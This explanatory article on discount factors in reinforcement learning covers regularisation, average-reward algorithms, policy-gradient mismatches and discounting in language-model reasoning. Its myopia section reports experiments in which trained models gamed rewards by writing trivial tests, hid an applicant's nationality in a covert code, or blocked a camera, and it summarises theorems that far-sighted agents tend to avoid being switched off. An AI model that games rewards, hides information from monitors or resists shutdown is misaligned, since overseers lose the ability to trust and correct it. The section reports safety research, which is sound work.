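Suppose the task has γ = 0.99 but the designer trains with 0.9. Multiplying the shift by 1.1, which only changes the speed of learning, gives

1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s) − 0.1V(s)

The first three terms are the ordinary shift at γ = 0.99, with rewards 1.1 times as large. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero by a tenth of its size. Training with the lower γ therefore has the same effect as training with the right one and penalising large values, much as statisticians do with large coefficients in a regression.

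Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems, each on a grid of 16 squares. A lower γ gave much more accurate values when there was little data, and so did an ordinary penalty on large values. They also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps and scored the results without discounting. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with all 200,000 steps. With fewer steps, a lower γ generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot, but the results varied widely between robots. A lower γ helped less when the data covered some states far more than others.

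*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) explains why uneven data is a problem. It proves that planning with γ = 0.9 leads to the same policy as planning with γ = 0.99 and altered transition probabilities. In the altered model, the agent moves according to the probabilities estimated from the data with probability 10/11, and with probability 1/11 it jumps to a state drawn from a distribution that is the same for every state and action. The possible jump adds the same amount to the value of every action in every state, so it can't affect which action is best, and the rest of the formula has a discount factor of 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9.

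An agent could make the same change by adding imaginary observations to its data. For these to make up one eleventh of the total, it would need one for an action it had tried ten times and 100 for an action it had tried 1,000 times. This is backwards, because the estimates based on ten trials are the ones that need correcting.

Rathnam and colleagues instead choose the weight on the imaginary observations separately for each state and action, to minimise the expected squared error in its transition probabilities. If an action leads to one of two states with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the imaginary observations are split equally between them, the best weight is about 15 per cent after ten trials and 0.2 per cent after 1,000. Lowering γ gives a weight of 9 per cent in both cases. They report that across their test environments, even adding the same number of imaginary observations for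 every action did better than lowering γ. Their corresponding methods for learning without a model did less well. A designer who has a model and little data can therefore do better by adding imaginary observations than by lowering γ, and can keep the discount factor that the task calls for.

### Myopia as a safety measure

Some safety researchers want short-sighted agents because an agent that gives no weight to later rewards has nothing to gain from influencing them, whether by tampering with a sensor or misleading the person who gives the reward.

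Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter took this idea furthest in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their theoretical agent cares only about reward in the current episode. A human operator gives that reward from inside a sealed room that also contains the agent's computer. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent arranged outside could raise its reward for that episode. They argue that an agent with enough experience will learn this and lose interest in the outside world. The proof needs an assumption about which models of the world the agent ends up believing, and the agent is useful only for work that one person can finish and judge in the room.

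Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method closer to ordinary training in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). They want to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designer would not want. The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its current step, as if γ were 0. An overseer adds an approval reward for each step, based on a prediction of how useful the step will be later, to keep the agent from acting foolishly.

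This resembles the bus manager with γ = 0, whose reward for a replacement already included the later benefits. With MONA the forecasts come from the overseer, so the agent learns only plans that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks that they built to invite cheating:

- **Writing tests.** A language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
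- **Judging loans.** A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the score was about the best possible without it.
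- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. Each step costs 0.01. Blocking the camera with one box lets the agent score with both, which pays as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent with a long horizon learned to do this, and one trained with MONA did not.

In the two language tasks, both methods received the same rewards, so only the horizon differed. But these are small demonstrations, and the language tasks have just two steps each. Farquhar and colleagues told the model in the first task to be a bad programmer, since otherwise it would have had little left to learn. In the loan task, they once accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the nationality. The loan task therefore shows that long-horizon training can produce a hidden code, but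 it is weaker evidence that monitoring causes one.

The box task also shows what happens between the extremes, when the agent has a moving horizon of several steps. Unlike a low γ, such a horizon gives no direct weight to rewards past the limit, however large they are. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When approval was less accurate, the agent was less likely to finish the task unless it had a longer horizon. Even with quite inaccurate approval, the agent got good results without cheating over a range of horizons.

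The overseer has to base approval on predicted results, not observed ones. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of the rewritten loan applications with the results a fixed copy of the model got from them, the agent learned to influence the copy and the hidden code came back.

MONA does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. It also rules out good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They wrote in January 2025 that systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and that it was meant for more capable ones.

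They also accept Richard Ngo's objection that a model may have long-term aims that its training didn't directly reward. A γ of 0 removes one reason for an agent to plan ahead but doesn't stop it from doing so.

### Training that looks further ahead than the agent

The training process can also restore a horizon that the designer removed. Suppose an action earns 1 now and lowers the next reward by 2. An agent with γ = 0 takes it every time and loses 1 per step overall. Suppose a designer then trains ten copies of this agent and, every 1,000 steps, replaces those with the lowest total reward with duplicates of the best. A copy that happens to avoid the action will outscore the others and be duplicated. After enough rounds, the surviving agents avoid the action, as an agent that counted the next reward would, although γ is still 0.

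In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike found this effect in experiments with a similar choice. In this example the result is an improvement, but the same selection would favour a copy that wrote trivial tests at one step to earn an easy reward at the next. A designer who relies on myopia therefore has to check the period over which every part of the process compares results, including any automatic tuning and the choice of which trained version to keep.

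### Long horizons and open options

Several of the earlier arguments favour a γ close to 1, and there is a safety argument against it. Suppose an agent has to choose between a dead end, where it receives the same reward at every step for ever, and a junction. At the junction it receives one reward, then moves to any of three other states and stays there. Draw all five rewards at random between 0 and 1. The junction is better if

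(1−γ) × junction reward + γ × best of the three > dead-end reward

The junction reward averages 0.5 and the best of the three rewards beyond it averages 0.75, so the left-hand side averages 0.5 + 0.25γ. This is also the chance that the junction is better, because the dead-end reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance is 50 per cent at γ = 0, 72.5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and almost 75 per cent at γ = 0.999. With 100 states beyond the junction instead of three, it approaches 99 per cent as γ approaches 1.

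Alexander Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). If one choice leads to more possible long-run outcomes than another, then for γ near 1 the best policy under most reward functions is to make that choice. This is worrying for a machine that people can switch off. Being switched off leaves only one long-run outcome, so the best policy under most reward functions would avoid it.

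The theorems assume a finite MDP that the agent can observe completely, and they describe the best policies for a reward, which a training method may not find. An agent that never discovers how to avoid the off switch won't avoid it, even if doing so would earn more reward. "Most reward functions" refers to a count of the possibilities produced by swapping rewards between states, but designers don't choose rewards at random. If a designer gives the dead end a reward of 1 and every other state less, the agent chooses the dead end at any γ.

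Critics are right that, because of these assumptions, the theorems can't give the probability that a real system will resist being switched off. But the example shows how precise a designer would have to be. If the dead end has a reward of 0.9 and the other rewards are random, an agent with γ near 1 accepts the dead end 73 per cent of the time when there are three alternatives, and about 0.003 per cent of the time when there are 100. At γ = 0 only the junction's own reward matters, and the agent accepts the dead end 90 per cent of the time, however many states lie beyond the junction.

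## Check that training optimises the rule that was written down

A designer can choose one rule and then train the agent with a program that follows another. The γ in the program may differ from the γ in the objective, and it can appear in more than one place. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate symbol for each place.

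| Symbol | Where it appears | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| γ | The score for a finished policy | How much later reward matters |
| γ_C | The program's estimate of the reward that will follow a state | How far ahead the estimate looks |
| γ_A | The weight, γ_A to the power t, on what the program learns from step t | How much the program learns from late steps |

In theory all three should be equal, but engineers usually score policies by their undiscounted total, set γ_C to something like 0.99 and give every step the same weight.

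To find out which rule a program follows, the designer can first check which number is used to choose between two finished policies. They can then run the program on a problem where the rules are known to give different answers. For example, a program that settles on the first of the two loops is not maximising average reward.

### Two rooms that look the same

Naik and colleagues argue that the discounted rule often fails to define a best policy in an endless task. A policy is usually called optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose a separate action for every state. But most large problems have too many states for that, so the agent uses a neural network or some other compact formula, which can represent only some of the possible policies.

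Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, A and B, which look the same to it, so it has to follow the same policy in both. Pressing a red button pays 1 in room A and nothing in room B. Pressing a green button pays 1.2 in room B and nothing in room A. With γ = 0.8, the values are:

| Policy | Value from room A | Value from room B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 2.78 | 2.22 | 0.5 |
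| Always green | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.6 |
| Red in A, green in B | 5.44 | 5.56 | 1.1 |

The policy in the last row is best from both rooms, but this agent can't follow it. Of the other two, red is better from room A and green is better from room B. Choosing a button at random doesn't help, because pressing red more often always raises the value from A and lowers the value from B. So no policy the agent can use has the highest discounted value from both rooms, but one does have the highest average reward.

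We can judge each policy by its discounted value from the starting state. If the agent starts in room A, red is best. This is a proper objective, and many papers on policy-gradient methods use it. So the title of Naik and colleagues' paper, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, is too strong if read on its own.

They argue that this objective gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life. An agent in an endless task may never return to its starting state. In the example, pressing red is better from room A only because it gives a reward at the first step. After 1,000 steps, the agent that presses red has received a total reward of 500, and the agent that presses green has received 600.

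The objection is convincing if γ is only a computational device. But if γ = 0.8 represents a real 20 per cent chance of stopping at each step, the agent runs for five steps on average, and it makes sense to give its early steps more weight.

### Averaging the discounted values

Another option is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there. This removes the effect of γ on the ranking. Let v(s) be a policy's discounted value from state s, r(s) the expected reward there, r̄ the policy's average reward and V the weighted average of the values:

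1. The Bellman equation says that v(s) = r(s) + γ × the expected value of the next state.
2. Averaging both sides over the states the agent visits gives V = r̄ + γV, because the next states occur in the same long-run proportions as the current ones.
3. Therefore V = r̄/(1−γ).

For a fixed γ, ranking policies by V is therefore the same as ranking them by average reward. A cycle that pays 1, 0, 1, 0, … shows how this works:

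| γ | Value just before a 1 | Value just before a 0 | Average of the two | Multiplied by 1−γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5 | 0.5 |

Naik and colleagues note that the same argument works for any fixed list of weights with a finite sum. It does not cover the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + κn), whose sum is infinite.

Most discounted methods don't maximise average reward. Q-learning, for example, picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, without accounting for how that choice changes the time spent in other states. So at γ = 0.8 it takes the first of the two loops. But the average discounted value over all the states is 1 on the first loop and 2 on the second, so the second loop is better. The choice of γ has no effect on the goal only if the algorithm maximises that average.

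### Judging history from one date or from all of them

A government that discounts welfare from today does much the same as a designer who judges an agent from its starting state. Both evaluate the whole future from one point in time and give more weight to what happens near that point.

The averaging result suggests instead counting each generation's forward-looking judgement equally. Suppose every generation discounts later welfare with γ = 0.9. The first generation's welfare counts only in its own judgement, with a weight of 1. The second generation's welfare counts in two judgements, with weights of 1 and 0.9, for a total of 1.9. The eleventh generation's total is 6.9, and the totals approach 10. After the first few dozen generations, all generations have almost equal weight, even though each one discounts.

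This shows that discounting from the present favours the present because it counts only the present generation's judgement. This argument for equal weight is incomplete, since it gives the first generations less weight than later ones just because fewer people came before them.

Unlike the designer, a government also moves its reference date forward each year. With a constant γ this normally causes no reversals, but that is guaranteed only if the agent can choose its action freely in every situation. If the agent in the two rooms had to press the same button for the rest of its life, it would choose red when judging from room A and green when judging from room B a step later.

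### The missing discount in policy-gradient programs

A *policy-gradient method* repeatedly changes a policy's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in the direction that should raise the return fastest. This direction is the *gradient*. Many such methods combine an *actor* that chooses actions with a *critic* that estimates their value.

If the objective is the discounted return from the start, γ should discount both the critic's estimate and the actor's updates. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a better choice at step 200 would raise the discounted value from that step by 1. Seen from the start, the improvement is worth 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13, so the actor's update at that step should have a weight of 0.13. Most programs discount the critic's estimate but omit this weight, so they give equal weight to updates at step 200 and step 0.

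The common update optimises neither the discounted return nor the undiscounted total. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) shows this with a task of at most two steps. The agent continues to the second step with probability p and then earns 1 with probability q, so its expected total is pq and its discounted return is γpq. The table shows how much a small increase in p or q raises each objective, and how much weight the common update gives to that increase.

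| | Increase in p | Increase in q |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted total, pq | q | p |
| Discounted return, γpq | γq | γp |
| Common update | γq | p |

The common update treats the first decision as if the objective were discounted and the second as if it weren't. Unless γ = 1, this update isn't the gradient of any smooth objective. If it were, its p component would change with q at the same rate as its q component changes with p, but the first rate is γ and the second is 1.

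An update can work well without being a gradient. Temporal-difference learning, for example, is generally not one, but it reliably finds good value estimates under standard conditions. Nota and Thomas therefore also give an example in which the common update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has two actions, must use the same policy at every step, and has γ = 0:

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
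|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| Always the second action | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

The third reward depends on the action at the second step. The first action is the right choice both for an agent that cares only about the first reward and for one that cares about the total. But the common update gives equal weight to the immediate rewards at the first and second steps. The first action's immediate reward is 2 higher at the first step and 4 lower at the second, so the agent learns to choose the second action. If the missing factor were restored, the second step would have a weight of 0 and the agent would learn to choose the first action. According to the paper, similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

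*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) bounds the gap between the common update and the gradient of the undiscounted total. That total is a weighted sum of the discounted values of all states, where each state's weight is the chance of starting there plus 1−γ times the expected number of later visits. The common update includes the effect of a policy change on the values but omits its effect on the number of visits. The upper bound on the resulting error is proportional to 1−γ, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the bound to a tenth.

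Philip Thomas showed in 2014 that a related update follows the average reward if the policy doesn't affect which states the agent visits. This is a strong assumption, since influencing future states is usually the reason to plan ahead.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed eight algorithms from a popular software library. All eight leave out the second discount factor. Only one of the original papers pointed this out, and two made false statements about the gradient. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas clarify that their theorem covers only the plain update in tasks that end. Several of the eight algorithms add other features, so the theorem doesn't show that the complete versions lack an objective.

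### Why the mismatch often helps

Zhang and colleagues tested the mismatch on simulated robots with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. They first scored policies by undiscounted return, weighted all steps equally and varied only the critic's γ_C. The best γ_C was always below 1, and setting it to 1 usually made results worse.

The extra noise in long-horizon estimates is only part of the reason. They gave the critic several sampled next states at each step instead of one, which should reduce noise. This did little harm at γ_C = 0.99, but at γ_C = 1 it lowered performance considerably in four of six tasks. They infer that a long horizon also makes the critic worse at estimating the value of states it hasn't trained on, because the network has a harder function to learn.

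They then scored policies by discounted return, for which the theory requires the second factor. The common program, which omits that factor, still did better than the correct one in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. Late steps add little to a discounted score, but the network still learns useful things about walking from them.

To test this explanation, they reversed the sign of every reward after the step where the discount weight fell below 0.05 (step 59 at γ = 0.95), so what the agent learned from late steps was wrong for early ones. The common program did much worse than the correct one in 10 of the 12 combinations.

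They also tried a compromise, in which late steps train a shared part of the network but don't directly change the policy that controls the robot. It did better than the correct program in all 8 combinations where the common program had beaten it, and roughly matched the common program in 5 of them. With reversed rewards, it did about as well as the correct program. A designer can therefore leave out the second factor when late states require much the same behaviour as early ones. If late states require different behaviour, as when a machine has a separate shutdown procedure, the designer should restore the factor or try the compromise.

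### Learning the average reward directly

A designer who wants the best average reward can use an algorithm that has no γ. Anton Schwartz proposed the first widely known one, R-learning, in 1993. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains that R-learning estimates the average reward and judges each action by how far its results are above or below that average.

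Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give a version with a proof that it finds the best average. They call it *Differential Q-learning*. The program keeps a relative value Q for each action in each state, and one estimate of the average reward, R̄. After each step it does the following:

1. Calculate the error: reward − R̄ + the highest Q in the next state − the Q of the action just taken.
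2. Add a small fraction of the error to that Q.
3. Add a small fraction of the error to R̄.

Here are three steps with the bus engine, starting from zero and adding a tenth of the error each time.

| Action and result | Error | New Q for that action | New R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at low mileage, earn 1, mileage stays low | 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Keep at low mileage, earn 1, mileage becomes high | 1 − 0.10 + 0 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
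| Replace at high mileage, pay 0.5, mileage becomes low | −0.5 − 0.18 + 0.18 − 0 = −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

With enough experience and gradually smaller fractions, R̄ approaches 0.5, the best possible average. The highest Q at high mileage settles 1 below the highest Q at low mileage, the same gap as in the earlier bias calculation.

Using the error to update R̄ lets it approach the average reward of the best policy even while the agent is following a different one. A plain average of all rewards so far would be lowered by the actions the agent sometimes tries at random while learning.

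The proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other and never stops trying any action in any state. The agent can try some actions much more often than others, as long as the ratio between the most and least frequent stays finite. The proof also requires a separate table entry for each action in each state, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

Wan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a queue for ten servers. Customers pay 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the agent decides whether to serve or reject the one at the front. Accepting everyone earns about 2.2 per step. Over 80,000 steps, the algorithm learned to keep servers free for customers who pay more and reached about 2.6. The best possible average is nearly 2.7. It reached a similar level across a wide range of settings. An older method, RVI Q-learning, did as well only if the designer picked a suitable reference state and action.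 The best choices were ones that occur often under a good policy, and a designer may not know these in advance.

When actions take different amounts of time, the ordinary mean of their reward rates can differ from the agent's overall rate. If one job earns 10 in an hour and the next earns 10 in nine hours, the hourly rates are 10 and 1.11, and their ordinary mean is 5.56. But the agent has earned 20 in ten hours, a rate of 2. The harmonic mean of the two rates is also 2, and the 2026 paper bases its method for such tasks on this kind of mean.

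Average-reward methods still have weaker guarantees than discounted ones. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) traces this to the missing γ, without which updates aren't guaranteed to shrink errors at every step, so separate runs of some earlier methods could settle on different values. The paper proposes an algorithm that uses samples from two independent runs of the process in each update. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, describes a similar problem with policy gradients, because a standard formula for comparing two discounted policies breaks down as γ approaches 1. His replacement depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process.

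### Keeping γ and subtracting the average

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, combine the two approaches. Their method subtracts the estimated average from every reward but keeps γ in front of the next state's value. This removes a large constant from the values. In a cycle that pays 3, 0, 0, for example, the average is 1, so every value includes an offset of 1/(1−γ):

| | Before the 3 | One step later | Two steps later |
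|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Ordinary value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

To choose well, an agent needs the differences between values, which are about 1 or 2 in both cases. With ordinary values at γ = 0.99, the network must also learn an offset of 100, and a 2 per cent error in that offset can hide the differences. Centring also makes learning insensitive to a constant added to every reward. On the queuing task, Q-learning with centring did not perform worse as γ approached 1.

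The method depends on a good estimate of the average reward, because an error of k in the estimate shifts every value by k/(1−γ). In one of the paper's tests, the agent evaluated a policy with an average reward of 0.25 while following another with an average of about 0.5. A plain average of the rewards it received was therefore about 0.25 too high, which shifts every value by about 25 at γ = 0.99. Updating the average from the temporal-difference error, as Differential Q-learning does, reduces this problem.

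Centring makes a high γ easier to use, but it doesn't turn the discounted rule into the average rule. In an endless task, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers every discounted return by the same amount, so the best policy for a given γ stays the same. In a task that can end, subtracting the constant changes the objective, because it gives the agent a reason to end the task sooner or later than before.

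Later tests give mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that centring increased reward per step by an average of 9, 22, 51 and 158 per cent in four sets of comparisons on simulated robots, and by 11 per cent on Atari video games. The largest increases may partly reflect poor results without centring. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) found that performance still fell in some tasks at high γ, even with centring. A designer should still compare several values of γ by the average reward they produce.

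### Discounting the reasoning of language models

A language model writes text in pieces called *tokens*, each usually a word or part of a word. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. A checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Such training normally uses γ = 1, so the expected return is the chance of a correct answer. If γ = 0.99, a common value for robots, were applied at each token, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would have a weight of only 0.00004. At γ = 0.9999 the weight would be 0.90.

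Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use a γ slightly below 1 to make models reason more briefly. They prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best available policy has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful answers on average. If γ is too low, the model gives up accuracy to save tokens. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 90 per cent of the time and takes 400 tokens, and another is right 85 per cent of the time and takes 200. The longer one has the higher expected discounted return only if γ is above about 0.9997.

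They made four main choices in their training method:

- They discounted only the tokens used for reasoning. Discounting the whole response cost 0.5 to 1 percentage point of accuracy on one test, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.
- They discounted only the reward for a correct answer, and left the separate reward for correct formatting at full weight. VERL, a popular training library, discounts both if the user sets a γ below 1.
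- They penalised large changes from a recent copy of the model, since it might otherwise learn to stop early and forget how to reason.
- They gave the discounted models extra attempts where necessary, so that shorter answers didn't mean less training data.

To choose γ, they lowered it as far as they could without reducing accuracy in training. They then compared the discounted and undiscounted models on separate test problems:

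| Model | Test | Accuracy without and with discounting | Tokens without and with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1%, 91.1% | 218, 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9%, 81.1% | 125, 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8%, 64.6% | 491, 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5%, 24.8% | 328, 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0%, 19.3% | 1,264, 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9%, 35.7% | 1,060, 708 |
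| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0%, 10.7% | 891, 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1%, 34.8% | 798, 684 |

Answers became 13 to 37 per cent shorter in these comparisons, with little change in accuracy on the larger tests. Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025 is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems. The models are small, and most of their answers are short. A model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens would need a γ much closer to 1, since even at 0.9999 a correct answer after 20,000 tokens has a weight of only 0.14.

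In this method, γ penalises computing time only for correct answers, since a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whether it takes 10 tokens or 4,000. A developer who also wants to shorten failed attempts could subtract a small fixed amount from the reward for every token.

### Measuring the time preference of a trained model

The γ used in training doesn't show how a language model will weigh rewards at different dates. A γ of 0.999 per token makes a correct answer worth less if it takes more text, but the model doesn't learn from it whether £100 today is better than £110 next month. The model may have picked up preferences about timing from the human writing it was trained on.

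Researchers can measure a model's time preferences by giving it choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to choose between amounts of money at different delays. The discounting implied by its answers closely followed a hyperbola. People's answers often follow a similar curve, so the model may simply be reproducing a pattern in its training data.

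Choices made on a single date test only stationarity, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o would abandon its plans. To test time consistency, researchers would have to present the same choice again once the earlier payment was due. They would also need to decide whether to show the model its original answer, since a new conversation normally starts without it.

A model's choices about money do not reveal its rate of pure time preference, because they may also reflect inflation, interest or risk. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the model to compare equally bad illnesses at different dates.

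A model's stated preferences may also differ from what it does as an agent. A developer who wants an agent to run a shop could test it in a simulation where spending on repairs lowers this month's profit but raises later profits. Varying the size of the later gain, the delay before it and the time left in the simulation would show how far ahead the agent looks when running a shop.
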